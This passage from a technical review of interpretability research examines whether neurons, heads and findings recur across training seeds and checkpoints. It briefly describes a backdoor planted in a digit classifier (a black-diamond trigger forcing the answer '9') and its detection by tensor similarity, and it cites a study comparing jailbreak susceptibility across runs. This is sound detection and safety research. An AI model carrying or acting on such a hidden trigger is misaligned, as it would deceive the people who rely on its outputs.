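where E is the average over all possible inputs, drawn independently from a standard bell curve. We can calculate this average exactly from the coefficients, without running the network on any data. For P and Q, the similarity is 1. If we compare x² − y² with x² alone, E[f·g] is 2, E[f²] is 4 and E[g²] is 3, so the similarity is 2/√12, or about 0.58. A similarity of 1 guarantees that the two functions are equal up to a positive factor. For deeper networks the full table would be too large, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues work through it layer by layer, and do the averaging in step 2 within each layer.

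One of their tests used a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a network's behaviour when a trigger appears. They trained a network to read photographed house numbers, then taught it to answer "9" whenever an image contained a small black diamond. Comparing the network's outputs on ordinary images before and after this second step barely revealed the change. Tensor similarity, which needed no images of the trigger, revealed it more clearly, especially when the researchers looked only at the part of the tensor for the digit 9.

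Most of the experiments compared checkpoints of a single run, where neurons keep their numbers, but one smaller experiment compared seeds. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a second network from another seed on different images of house numbers, and recorded how its tensor changed when it learned to recognise 9s. They compared the first network with this recorded change at each stage of its training. The similarity rose when the first network learned to recognise 9s, fell when it forgot them and rose again when it relearned them. A change measured in one run could therefore identify the same change in another without matching neurons.

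The method's main limitation is that it works only for these polynomial networks, and most current models use other nonlinearities. The method also compares what networks compute rather than how they compute it. P and Q have a similarity of 1, even though a finding about switching off Q's first neuron has no counterpart in P. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues suggest applying the measure to smaller parts of a network as a next step.

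Tensor similarity can also be too strict. Because it includes inputs that never occur in practice, two runs could agree on all realistic data and still get a low score. In a test on nine kinds of artificial data, its correlation with the similarity of the networks' actual outputs was above 0.9 for eight of them. In the ninth, one of the four inputs was always −10, and the correlation fell to 0.61.

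### The case for neurons as clean units

The argument against neurons relies heavily on superposition, which some researchers now dispute. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence. In a well-known example, a car feature in InceptionV1 appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and researchers assumed that later neurons would recover it from them. Cammarata, who helped discover the example, now reports that no later neurons do. After changes to the network's design, but not to its size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

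Cammarata also examined Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. By a rough estimate, 90% of these halves had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. The exact figures depend on the threshold below which activations are ignored and on what counts as one job. Cammarata thinks many apparently mixed neurons started with one concept and expanded to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself".

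In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. It contributes the name "John" in both cases, since the tool is called John the Ripper. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. They also found that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers of a model.

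Even if each neuron is clean, a single prediction may still involve many of them. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) kept only the most active 8% or so of the neurons in the selected parts of one model, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 models. The share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. To transfer a complete account of one prediction, a researcher would therefore have to match far more neurons in the largest model than in the smallest.

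Neurons that each represent a single concept would still make matching easier. If the layer with six concepts had six such neurons, all 720 ways of assigning concepts to neurons would be reorderings of one another, and matching could solve the problem completely. Neurons also have an advantage over SAE features because they are part of the network itself and don't depend on the seed used to train a second network.

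But two networks can both have neurons that are easy to interpret without having the same neurons. Every neuron in the toy networks A and D has one clear job, yet D has no neuron that computes relu(x) or relu(−x). Cammarata found that a small network may have one neuron for all cars, while a larger one has separate neurons for different kinds of car. Two networks of the same size could also divide cars differently, one by shape and the other by colour. All their neurons would be easy to interpret, but few would match. Neither the estimate for Qwen3-32B nor Shone and Dunlap's comparison between layers shows how often this happens, because neither involves a second training run.

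Neurons do seem to keep their roles during fine-tuning. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of their base models and found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had. This supports transferring findings by neuron index from a base model to its fine-tuned copies, which inherit its numbering.

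## Does breaking the symmetry give each neuron a stable role?

Independent runs don't inherit their neuron numbering from a shared base model, so neuron 17 will have the same role in all of them only if the network's design gives it that role. Frozen weights might do that, but loss barriers alone can't confirm it. Bürgin and colleagues compared the neurons' activations directly and developed a theory of when such designs should work.

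Their theory distinguishes two kinds of symmetry breaking. Structural symmetry breaking means that no reordering of the neurons leaves the network's function exactly unchanged. Effective symmetry breaking means that, on real data, training also puts the same role at the same index in every run. A design can break the symmetry structurally but not effectively, because real data covers only a small part of all possible inputs. For example, two neurons might respond differently to an image that never occurs but still be interchangeable on every photograph in the dataset.

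### One formula for several methods

The frozen weights of Lim and colleagues, the syre method and some other designs all replace a layer's weight table W with

W_eff = F + D ⊙ W.

F and D are tables of constants that are the same in every run, and training can change only W. F adds a constant to each weight. D multiplies each trainable weight by a constant, so training has no effect where D is 0.

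| Design | F | D |
|---|---|---|
| W-asymmetric network | Random values at the frozen positions, 0 elsewhere | 0 at the frozen positions, 1 elsewhere |
| syre | A random value for every weight | Random values close to 1 |
| Sparse network | 0 everywhere | 0 for missing connections, 1 elsewhere |
| Linear residual connection | The identity matrix | 1 everywhere |

In the last design, neuron 17 permanently receives a copy of input 17. Theory-Init initializes its middle layers in much the same way, but training can erase the pattern.

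### What a role costs a neuron

Even if two neurons can compute the same function, one may need much larger weights to do it. Bürgin and colleagues define the realisation cost of a function h for neuron i as

cost_i(h) = the smallest ‖w‖ with which neuron i computes h on the data,

where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the neuron's squared trainable weights. The fixed part F is free. If the neuron cannot compute h at all, the cost is infinite.

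Weight decay penalises large weights, and gradient training tends to favour small ones even without it. If a role requires small weights in neuron 1 but large weights in neuron 2, we expect neuron 1 to take that role in most runs.

Bürgin and colleagues illustrate this with two neurons that receive four inputs. The inputs depend on only two underlying numbers, a and b, and arrive as

(a, εa, b, εb).

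The design has no fixed part (F = 0). Neuron 1 receives only the first and fourth inputs, and neuron 2 only the second and third. If ε = 0.1, the inputs are a, 0.1a, b and 0.1b. To compute relu(b), neuron 2 needs a weight of 1 on the third input, while neuron 1 needs a weight of 10 on the fourth, because that input is only 0.1b.

| Function | Cost for neuron 1 | Cost for neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| relu(a) | 1 | 10 |
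| relu(b) | 10 | 1 |

If neuron 1 computes relu(a) and neuron 2 computes relu(b), the squared weights add up to 2. If they swap functions, the total is 200. Weight decay therefore strongly favours the first assignment in every run, although either neuron can compute either function.

The result depends on the data as much as on the design. At ε = 0, neuron 1 cannot detect b, so the roles are fixed. At ε = 1, the inputs are a, a, b and b, so each neuron can read both numbers at a cost of 1, and exchanging roles adds no cost. The structural theorem of Lim and colleagues still applies, because the two neurons have different masks, but the data never contains an input like (1, 0, 0, 0) that would distinguish them.

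### Why masking alone often fails

Real inputs are usually closer to ε = 1 than to ε = 0. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, so a neuron that receives no input from one pixel can approximate its value from the pixels around it. Activations inside a network are correlated too, because they often vary in far fewer directions than there are neurons.

Bürgin and colleagues measure this with coherence. Suppose each neuron has d inputs but the data varies in only k independent directions. Let U be a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span the data. The coherence ν is the largest diagonal entry of UUᵀ. It is close to 1 if a single input carries almost all the information about some direction. Its minimum, k/d, occurs when every direction is spread evenly over the inputs. In the two-neuron example, ν is 1/(1 + ε²), which is 0.99 at ε = 0.1 and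 0.5 at ε = 1.

They prove that, with random masks, a neuron's cost is nearly the same in every direction when coherence is low. Every neuron can then take any role about equally easily, so the masks hardly influence which role it gets.

To test this, they hid two numbers, a and b, in a list of 20 inputs. They copied each number to between 1 and 10 positions, so coherence ranged from 1 to 0.1, and filled the rest with zeros. Networks with 128 hidden neurons had to learn relu(a + b). F was zero, and each neuron had a 15% chance of being able to read any given input. The midpoint between two trained networks performed well without matching when coherence was high, but there was a high barrier when coherence was low.

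A rough calculation shows why. If a and b each appear once, a neuron has a 2.25% chance of being able to read both, so only about three of the 128 neurons can compute relu(a + b) alone. These are the same three in every run because every run uses the same masks. If each number appears ten times, a neuron has an 80% chance of being able to read at least one copy of a, and the same chance for b. About 83 neurons can then compute relu(a + b) alone, and different runs can use different ones.

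The networks trained on images showed the same weakness. W-asymmetric networks with all frozen weights set to zero had high barriers on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, as ordinary networks did, and matching lowered the barriers about as well in both kinds of network. Bürgin and colleagues also varied the share of frozen weights in the digit networks, but masking alone, without nonzero values in F, never produced strong agreement between neurons with the same number. The structural theorem covers exactly these networks with zeros at the frozen positions, so proving that the exact symmetry is gone does little to show whether neurons will have stable roles.

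### The cost of swapping two neurons

Unlike masks, large values in F give each neuron its own function before training starts and make that function harder for training to change.

For example, the toy network that returns x has two solutions, with incoming weights of (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Suppose F adds 1 to neuron 1's incoming weight and −1 to neuron 2's, and all the weights stay trainable. The network then has the first solution's incoming weights without any training, so the squared changes add up to 0. To reach the second solution, each incoming weight has to change by 2, so the squared changes add up to 8.

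This difference, the swap cost, is how much the total squared realisation cost increases when two neurons exchange functions. In the earlier syre example, with fixed values of 0.1 and −0.1, it was only 0.8.

For realistic layers, Bürgin and colleagues split the swap cost into three terms. One depends on the gap between the two neurons' fixed parts, one on how the trained parts add to that gap or make up for it, and one on differences between the two masks. When the fixed parts are much larger than the trained parts, the gap dominates, and

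swap cost ≈ 2 × gap² / μ,

where μ is the average squared entry of D. If F becomes ten times as large, the swap cost becomes about a hundred times as large. Only the part of the gap that shows up on the data counts. If two neurons' frozen weights differ only in directions in which the data never varies, the gap is zero.

Swapping two neurons also changes the order of the next layer's inputs. That layer's own fixed weights don't move with the swap, so it needs an adjustment too. The size of the adjustment depends on how differently the two neurons behave on the data. If their activations are identical, the next layer needs no adjustment, however large F is. Large fixed weights therefore cannot solve the problem of the earlier toy network with two identical neurons. They can only make such duplicates less likely, by giving the two neurons different starting functions.

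### When the fixed parts are too close together

If F is random, some pairs of neurons will get similar fixed parts by chance. Bürgin and colleagues show that the smallest gap in a layer of m neurons scales as

σ_F √k m^(−2/k),

where σ_F is the standard deviation of the values in F, and k is again the number of directions in which the data varies. A layer of 64 neurons has 2,016 pairs. If the data varies in only two directions, the fixed parts are like 64 points scattered on a sheet of paper, and some will almost touch. With 32 directions there is much more room.

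The experiment used networks with 64 neurons per layer and σ_F = 1, trained on an artificial dataset with five classes and an adjustable k. The table shows the smallest gap the formula gives, leaving out an unknown constant factor, and how far training accuracy at the midpoint between two networks fell below the two networks' average.

| Directions in the data (k) | Smallest gap, in units of σ_F | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) |
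|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 46.4 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 15.7 |
| 32 | 4.4 | 6.1 |

Accuracy drops less as the gap grows, as the theory predicts. But the drop for each k is an average over only two pairs of networks, and changing k also changes the classification task. The smallest gap also describes only one pair of neurons, and one interchangeable pair could hardly account for a 46-point drop. The estimated swap costs are more informative. Many pairs of neurons had low swap costs at k = 2, and almost none did at k = 32.

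Without nonzero fixed weights, most swap costs were near zero or negative. A negative swap cost means that the network would have had smaller weights with the two roles exchanged, so training had not found the assignment with the smallest weights. Even when one assignment clearly allows smaller weights than another, runs therefore won't necessarily all end up with the same assignment.

The smallest gap shrinks slowly as a layer widens. With k = 32, going from 64 to 512 neurons reduces it from about 4.4 to 3.8. Bürgin and colleagues conclude that, for realistic data, layers would have to be astronomically wide before close pairs became likely.

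The formula also suggests why fixing each neuron's bias doesn't lower the barrier. Lim and colleagues suspected that the symmetry has to be broken in the larger space of weights instead of at the level of neurons. Bürgin and colleagues' more specific explanation is that a bias is a single number, so the fixed parts all lie on one line (k = 1). In a layer of 512 neurons, the smallest gap is then only about 0.000004σ_F. The position codes from federated learning also give each neuron one number, so they probably have a similar weakness.

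### Leaving the neurons in place

The most direct test of neuron identity compares the identity permutation, which pairs neurons by number, with the best pairing that activation matching can find. If each neuron has a stable role, the identity permutation's total correlation should be almost as high as the best pairing's. In the earlier matching example, the totals are 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.4 for the identity permutation and 1.95 for the best pairing, so those neurons would fail the test.

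Bürgin and colleagues ran the test at increasing values of σ_F, on digit classifiers with hidden layers of 512 neurons and on ResNets eight times the usual width trained on CIFAR-10. Once σ_F was large enough, the identity pairing scored close to the best pairing in both kinds of network, and random pairings scored much lower. The digit classifiers showed the same pattern in every layer and throughout training.

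This is better evidence for transfer by index than a loss barrier, because it compares what neurons with the same number do on real inputs. It can also show when a low barrier is misleading. Lim and colleagues found that on handwritten digits, their σ-asymmetric networks, which use a different nonlinearity, had a lower barrier than ordinary networks (0.117 against 0.188). But when Bürgin and colleagues tested such networks, pairing neurons by number did no better than pairing them at random, so the lower barrier apparently came from something other than neuron order.

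The test has limits too. A high average over a layer can hide individual neurons that have moved, and correlation ignores outgoing weights.

The barrier results were more mixed. With large fixed weights, the digit networks could be averaged without matching, but this worked only partly for the ResNets. Matching also lowered the barrier between ResNets trained with syre, which surprised Bürgin and colleagues because these networks have no exact permutation symmetry. Matching should have had nothing to improve if every neuron already had the same role at the same index, so at least some roles had probably moved between runs.

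### Why large fixed weights make networks easy to average

A relu is linear on each side of zero, so if a neuron's weighted sum has the same sign in both networks, averaging the weights gives exactly the average of the two outputs, at least when both networks feed it the same inputs. Suppose the fixed part contributes 10 to the sum, and the trained part adds 1 in one run and subtracts 1 in the other. The sums are 11 and 9, and the averaged neuron outputs their average, 10. If the fixed part contributes only 0.5, the sums are 1.5 and −0.5, so the outputs are 1.5 and 0. The average output is then 0.75, but the averaged neuron outputs 0.5.

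Large fixed parts make such differences in sign rare. Let β be an upper limit on the size of the trained part relative to the fixed part. Bürgin and colleagues prove that the error from averaging one layer, relative to the fixed part, is at most proportional to β^(3/2), so dividing β by four divides the bound by eight. They also show that the loss barrier must be small when the averaged network's outputs are close to the average of the two networks' outputs.

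But this argument only requires the trained parts to be small compared with F. What the two runs learned could be completely unrelated, as the +1 and −1 in the example might be. This would explain how W-asymmetric networks can average well despite being far apart in weight space.

The very wide networks of Ito and colleagues also average well without matching, but they leave a different trace. Averaging them weakens both originals' signals at every layer, so the output of layer ℓ in the averaged network is about

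(½)^ℓ × (output of network A + output of network B).

At the fourth layer, each original contributes a sixteenth of its usual strength. If the shared fixed weights are responsible instead, each should contribute about half at every layer. A researcher who finds a low barrier could therefore distinguish the two explanations by measuring the size of the activations.

### The trade-off with learning

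Increasing F without limit would give every neuron a stable role but leave the network with little to learn. A network whose fixed weights dominate is close to a random-feature model, in which the hidden neurons keep their random starting weights and training adjusts only the output layer.

Bürgin and colleagues show what can go wrong when the target function is a single ReLU neuron with large incoming weights, a function that is easy for an ordinary network.

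1. A relu's output never changes by more than its input does. If training changes the hidden weights only a little and the output weights are moderate, the whole network therefore stays close to the random-feature model. They assume conditions that keep the typical difference below about 0.07.
2. An earlier theorem shows that a random-feature model has a typical error of more than 0.14 on this target, unless it has exponentially many neurons or exponentially large output weights.
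3. The trained part can make up at most 0.07 of that error, so an error of more than 0.07 remains.

An ordinary network could compute the target exactly with one hidden neuron. The proof concerns a two-layer network with more than 40 inputs and a deliberately difficult target whose incoming weights have a norm of at least 1,681, so we can't infer from it how much accuracy a network would lose on photographs. But Lim and colleagues saw slower training and lower test accuracy in some W-asymmetric networks, which is what we would expect if large fixed weights make useful features harder to learn.

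### Agreement that comes from F

The same trade-off makes it harder to interpret agreement between runs. If neuron 17 has the same role in ten runs, this may be because the data favours that role or because neuron 17 had the same frozen weights in every run.

For example, suppose we freeze neuron 1's incoming weight at 1 in the toy network, with no bias, so that it computes relu(x) in every run. We then train a second family of networks in which neuron 1 also has a frozen bias of 1, so that it computes relu(x + 1). On inputs between −1 and 1, the second family only has to subtract 1 from that neuron's output to return x, as network D does. Neuron 1 has a stable role within each family, but the two families can use different mechanisms for the same task, and studying more seeds from one family wouldn't reveal this.

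In real networks, much of the agreement may exist before training. If two untrained digit networks like those of Lim and colleagues share F and their inputs to a layer agree, the sums of neurons with the same number should correlate at about 0.99, because the frozen weights dominate those sums at the start. Such networks would pass the identity test before learning anything. The test also gave similar results throughout training, as we would expect if F accounts for much of the agreement.

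A finding may still transfer by index when F is the reason a neuron's role is stable. The reason doesn't matter for reusing an explanation of neuron 17 across runs with the same F. It does matter for claims about what networks learn from data, because ten runs that share F are not ten independent confirmations.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by training several networks with one F and several with another, then matching neurons between the two groups. Roles that appear in both groups are more likely to come from the data or the task, while roles that appear in only one probably depend on its frozen weights. Researchers could also calculate the trained part's contribution to each neuron's sum and check whether it correlates between runs at the same index. If it does, something the networks learned is in the same place across runs.

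### Transformers and the scale of the tests

Bürgin and colleagues also tried large fixed weights in a small Vision Transformer with eight layers, trained on CIFAR-10. With the fixed weights set to zero, the barrier between two runs was about the same as for ordinary transformers. With σ_F = 1, accuracy at the midpoint was substantially higher, but still well below the trained networks' accuracy. Raising σ_F to 2 made the transformers harder to train, so the researchers couldn't keep increasing it until the barrier disappeared.

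Part of the problem may be that Bürgin and colleagues froze individual entries in each weight table, as they had in the simpler networks, even though transformers have symmetries beyond neuron order. Theus and colleagues had to allow for rotations before the barrier disappeared in similar models. Bürgin and colleagues think a design that respects the structure of attention heads might work better.

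All the experiments used small image classifiers or artificial data, and none involved a language model. The main comparisons of barriers used eight pairs of networks for each design. Bürgin and colleagues didn't test whether switching off individual neurons broke the same behaviour in both runs, and they list more reliable neuron-level interpretability as future work.

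## How much of a network recurs across seeds and checkpoints?

Fixing neuron identity can help only with roles that recur across runs. If neuron 17 detects commas in one run and no neuron detects commas in the next, no numbering will make the finding transfer. Several groups have measured how many parts of a language model have a counterpart in another run. They studied ordinary models, so they had to search for the counterparts. Their figures give a rough estimate of how much matching could achieve. More roles might recur in networks with large frozen weights, because the runs share those weights.

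### Universal neurons

The best-known figures come from Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They ran five GPT-2 Medium models, trained from different seeds, on 100 million tokens of text. They correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other four, regardless of layer, and kept each neuron's best match in each of the other models. They repeated this with GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M.

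Because a best match can look good by chance, Gurnee and colleagues subtract a baseline. They multiply each layer's activations by a table of random numbers, which turns its neurons into random mixtures of neurons, and find the best match among those mixtures. A neuron's excess correlation is the average, over the four other models, of

(best correlation with a neuron) − (best correlation with a random mixture).

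They call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5. Suppose a neuron's best matches in the four other models have correlations of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, which average 0.8, and its best matches among the mixtures average 0.2. The excess is 0.6, so the neuron is universal. Another neuron might also average 0.8 but carry a signal that half the layer shares, so the mixtures average 0.5. Its excess is then only 0.3, and it isn't universal. The baseline therefore tests whether single neurons match better than arbitrary directions in the same layer, not only whether they match better than chance.

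| Model | Neurons | Universal neurons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 36,864 | 4.2% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 98,304 | 1.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 1.3% |

GPT-2 Medium has only 1,253 universal neurons, an average of about 52 of the 4,096 in each layer. A random sample of 20 neurons from GPT-2 Small would contain fewer than one universal neuron on average. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.5 threshold is arbitrary, and a lower one would give a larger share.

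The neurons that pass seem to recur in every run, not just in one pair. In GPT-2 Medium, a universal neuron's correlation with its best match was only about 0.1 higher in the most similar of the other four models than in the least similar. The best matches also tended to be at a similar depth in the network.

### What the shared neurons do

Most universal neurons have a clear interpretation, and Gurnee and colleagues sorted many of them into families with several hundred automated tests.

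| Family | Active when | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | The current token is a particular word or part of a word | Mostly the first two layers |
| Previous-token | The token before has some property, such as containing a comma | Mostly layers 4 to 6 |
| Position | The token is at a certain place in the text | Layers 0 to 2 |
| Syntax | The token is, for example, a negation, a plural or a certain verb form | Throughout |
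| Semantic | The text is about a certain topic, such as medicine or places in Canada | No single place reported |

Some unigram neurons respond to a single letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. Gurnee and colleagues found universal neurons of this kind for 18 of the 26 letters.

Some neurons raise the model's predicted probability of a related set of tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050, and others lower it. In all five versions of GPT-2 Medium, neurons that raise it became more common from about the middle of the network onwards, but those that lower it were the more common kind near the end. This is good evidence for transfer of description, since a researcher who had studied one version could predict roughly where in the others to find neurons that lower token probabilities, though not their indices.

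Many universal neurons have near-duplicates in the same network. In one case, 105 neurons responded to the token that marks the beginning of a text. This makes matching less certain, because a neuron in one run may have dozens of equally good partners in another. The toy network with two identical neurons has the same ambiguity, since the next layer can use either. However, few of the near-duplicates have nearly identical weights. Gurnee and colleagues think they may respond similarly to common inputs and differently to rare ones, or that the network may average several noisy versions of the same signal.

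### Does the share fall as models grow?

GPT-2 Medium has a much smaller share of universal neurons than GPT-2 Small. If the share keeps falling with size, a fixed numbering would be least useful in the large models that people most want to understand. But Shi and colleagues point out that the baseline alone could produce this drop. For example, a neuron's best match might have a correlation of 0.8 in both sizes of model, while the best random mixture reaches 0.25 in the small one and 0.35 in the large one. The excess then falls from 0.55 to 0.45, and the neuron stops counting as universal even though its match is just as good. Shi and colleagues suggest using the same baseline for every size.

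Size can't be the whole explanation. Pythia-160M has as many neurons as GPT-2 Small, but its share is close to GPT-2 Medium's. The training data or some other part of the setup must matter too.

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) count two neurons as shared if each is the other's best match among all neurons in the other network. This measure has no rotated baseline. In one experiment, they compared two seeds of Pythia at each of five sizes, all trained on the same amount of text.

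| Pythia model | Neurons | Shared by the two seeds | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31M | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70M | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160M | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410M | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The number of shared neurons grows roughly as the total number of neurons to the power 0.68. A model with ten times as many neurons would have nearly five times as many shared ones, so the fraction that is shared would fall by about half. Dravid and colleagues found similar trends between different families of language models, up to about 30 billion parameters.

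So the share also falls on a measure that Shi and colleagues' objection doesn't apply to. But mutual best matches have no minimum correlation, which is a weakness. Even untrained Pythia models had between 51 and 143 of them, about a tenth of the final count for the smallest model and only 2% for the largest. When Dravid and colleagues took different pairs of trained models and scrambled the order of the text positions in one model of each pair, only about 20 to 100 matches remained. Most of the matches in trained models must therefore come from neurons that respond to the same text.

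Near-duplicate neurons could make the count too low, because three similar neurons in each network may produce only one mutual match. Dravid and colleagues partly checked for this by also accepting pairs that were among each other's few best matches. They found more pairs, but the number still grew more slowly than network size.

The share of neurons in Pythia-160M that have a counterpart depends heavily on the measure. It is 1.3% by Gurnee and colleagues' test and 8.6% by Dravid and colleagues'.

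### Neurons over the course of training

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) studied when universal neurons appear and whether they last. They compared five seeds of GPT-2 Small a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training, using 5 million tokens. On average, 4.7% of neurons were universal at the first checkpoint, 5.6% at the second and 5.7% at the third. Most neurons that ever became universal therefore seem to have done so in the first quarter of training. These shares aren't directly comparable with the 4.2% above, because Nandan and colleagues compared one pair of models at a time instead of averaging over four.

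Dravid and colleagues found that the overlap was less steady at earlier checkpoints. After 1,000 training steps, the two seeds of Pythia-410M shared 9,770 neurons, almost twice as many as at the end. By 10,000 steps the number had dropped to 3,787, and from 25,000 steps onwards it stayed between about 5,100 and 5,200. Pythia-160M had a similar early peak, but the three smaller models did not. The larger models may all first learn neurons for the same simple word statistics, then replace some of them with more specialised ones.

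Nandan and colleagues found that over 80% of universal neurons stay universal from one checkpoint to the next. The share was above 90% in the last two layers and lowest in layers 2 to 5. If the set of universal neurons were random at each checkpoint, we would expect only about 5% to be universal again at the next one.

This is weaker evidence of a stable role than it sounds. Nandan and colleagues checked whether a neuron had a close match in another run at both checkpoints, but they didn't compare the neuron itself across checkpoints. A neuron that detected commas at the first checkpoint and years at the second would count as persistent if other runs had a comma neuron at the first and a year neuron at the second. Wilam's results on the code model show that the neurons most responsive to a feature can keep changing until the end of training.

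Nandan and colleagues also switched off all the universal neurons and found that the model's predictions changed a lot, particularly in the first layer. Switching off non-universal neurons had little effect. They say this control removed all the non-universal neurons, but those make up about 94% of the network, and a model could hardly lose so much without noticeable damage. The control group was probably far smaller, and any estimate of how much more a universal neuron matters than an ordinary one depends on its size. Dravid and colleagues also report that removing the shared neurons sharply reduces performance. If that holds up, a small shared population could still be useful, because it would include many of the neurons that researchers most want to explain.

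### Attention heads

Published circuits in language models often consist of attention heads, so it matters whether heads recur too. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained more than 1,200 small language models to find out. They trained 24 designs with two, four or eight layers from 50 seeds each, and two versions of GPT-2 Small from five seeds each.

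1. Run the models on 100 short texts. For each head, record a table of how much each token attends to itself and to every earlier token.
2. Compare a head's tables with those of every head in the same layer of another run, using cosine similarity, and average over the texts.
3. Take the best match in each of the other runs and average these scores. The result is the head's stability.

Attention heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. When Bali and colleagues let a head match one in any layer of the other network, most heads still matched one at about the same depth, though less consistently in the middle layers.

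Because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, the researchers replaced the Adam optimiser with AdamW, which adds weight decay. Heads became clearly more stable in models with eight or twelve layers, and the models' accuracy at predicting text hardly changed. This way of making runs more alike has unusually few drawbacks, whereas freezing weights can slow training and lower accuracy. It doesn't fix any head's number, however. The stability measure compares each head with its best match anywhere in the layer, so a head can score as stable even if its number changes between runs.

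Two heads that do different things can still have a positive cosine similarity. For example, one head might always attend to the previous token and another to the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so at that position both heads attend to the token itself. They attend to different tokens at every other position, so their similarity is 1/3 on a text of three tokens and 1/50 on a text of 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability falls sharply as texts get longer, and this effect may account for a small part of the fall.

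Idle heads are probably a bigger problem. Gurnee and colleagues note that heads often put all their attention on the first token, which effectively turns them off. Two heads that are off most of the time will look almost identical even if they do different things when on.

Heads in the early and late layers also resembled others in the same layer more than middle-layer heads did. If all eight heads in a layer have similar attention tables, a good match for any of them is easy to find in another run. The dip in the middle may therefore arise partly because heads there differ more from each other, which makes a good match harder to find and more informative. A baseline like the one for universal neurons would help separate this effect from weaker recurrence across runs.

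Some unstable heads still mattered to the network. Switching off an unstable head did relatively more damage in later layers than in earlier ones, though the correlations behind this result were small and noisy.

Bali and colleagues also found that the residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it. But they measured the residual stream with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how similar pairs of inputs are in each network's representation as a whole and isn't affected by rotations. This is an easier test than matching heads one to one, which may explain some of the difference in stability.

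### When a head appears and where

A head can recur at the same time in training, at the same place in the network, or both. The evidence on timing is encouraging. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied how language models handle words with several meanings, and found that the heads that seemed to help appeared at similar stages of training in Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) measured how strongly heads attend to the previous token in different seeds of Pythia-14M. In every seed, this attention started to change after about 1,000 training steps, whichever story was used as input.

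Location is less predictable. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) identified the types of head in several training runs of one small transformer. Every run had a head that attends to the current token, at least one that attends to the previous token, and at least one induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. The table gives their positions in three of the runs, written as layer:head number.

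| Run | Current-token head | Previous-token heads | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0:6 | 0:1 | 1:0 |
| Second | 0:2 | 0:4 | 1:6 |
| Third | 0:6 | 0:0 and 0:3 | 1:1 and 1:3 |

"Head 6 in layer 0 attends to the current token" is true in the first and third runs but not in the second. With so few heads in a layer, two runs are likely to agree like this by chance. More of the findings transfer after matching heads across runs, but the third run has two previous-token heads where the others have one, so the heads can't all be matched one to one. The description transfers to all three runs.

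This study also suggests that a head's training history, as well as its final behaviour, could help researchers match it to heads in other runs. The study tracked a measure of each head's complexity during training and grouped the heads of one run by the shape of their curves. The same groups mostly fitted the heads of the other runs, with a few errors, such as a previous-token head grouped with the current-token heads.

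The heads that perform a function can also change within a run, as the name-copying heads did in the work by Tigges and colleagues. Biderman and colleagues take this work as evidence that high-level mechanisms are consistent across checkpoints and model sizes. A description of a mechanism at one checkpoint may therefore still be accurate at a later one, even though a list of its head numbers would be out of date.

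### Initial weights and data order

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) tested whether the starting weights or the data order caused most of the differences between runs, by sharing one of the two at a time between models with one billion parameters. Neither made the models respond detectably more similarly to harmful prompts designed to get round safety training. Sharing the whole seed raised the correlation only slightly, from 0.81 to 0.84. This fits with Kwok and colleagues' finding that even tiny differences early in training can separate two runs. But the test measured only behaviour, and two models could respond differently and still share many of their neurons and heads.

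### Different runs, or roles spread over several neurons?

The low figures for neurons could mean that the runs learned different things, or that they learned the same things but spread them over their neurons differently. In the second case, a search for matching pairs of neurons would miss most of what the runs share.

A small example shows how much such a search can miss. Suppose the first run has four neurons, each responding to a different one of four unrelated concepts. In the second run, each of four neurons responds to all four concepts with equal strength but a different pattern of plus and minus signs. Every neuron in the first run then has a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5 with every neuron in the second. Once we subtract a baseline, the excess correlation is below 0.5, so no neuron counts as universal. But we can recover each concept exactly by adding and subtracting the second run's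 neuron activations. With 16 concepts instead of four, the correlations would be 0.25 in size.

Dravid and colleagues have a theory along these lines. They assume superposition, and that the feature of rank r has importance r^(−β), with β greater than 1. Each feature gets an isolation score s_r, which is high if one neuron responds to it and little else. The network chooses the scores to

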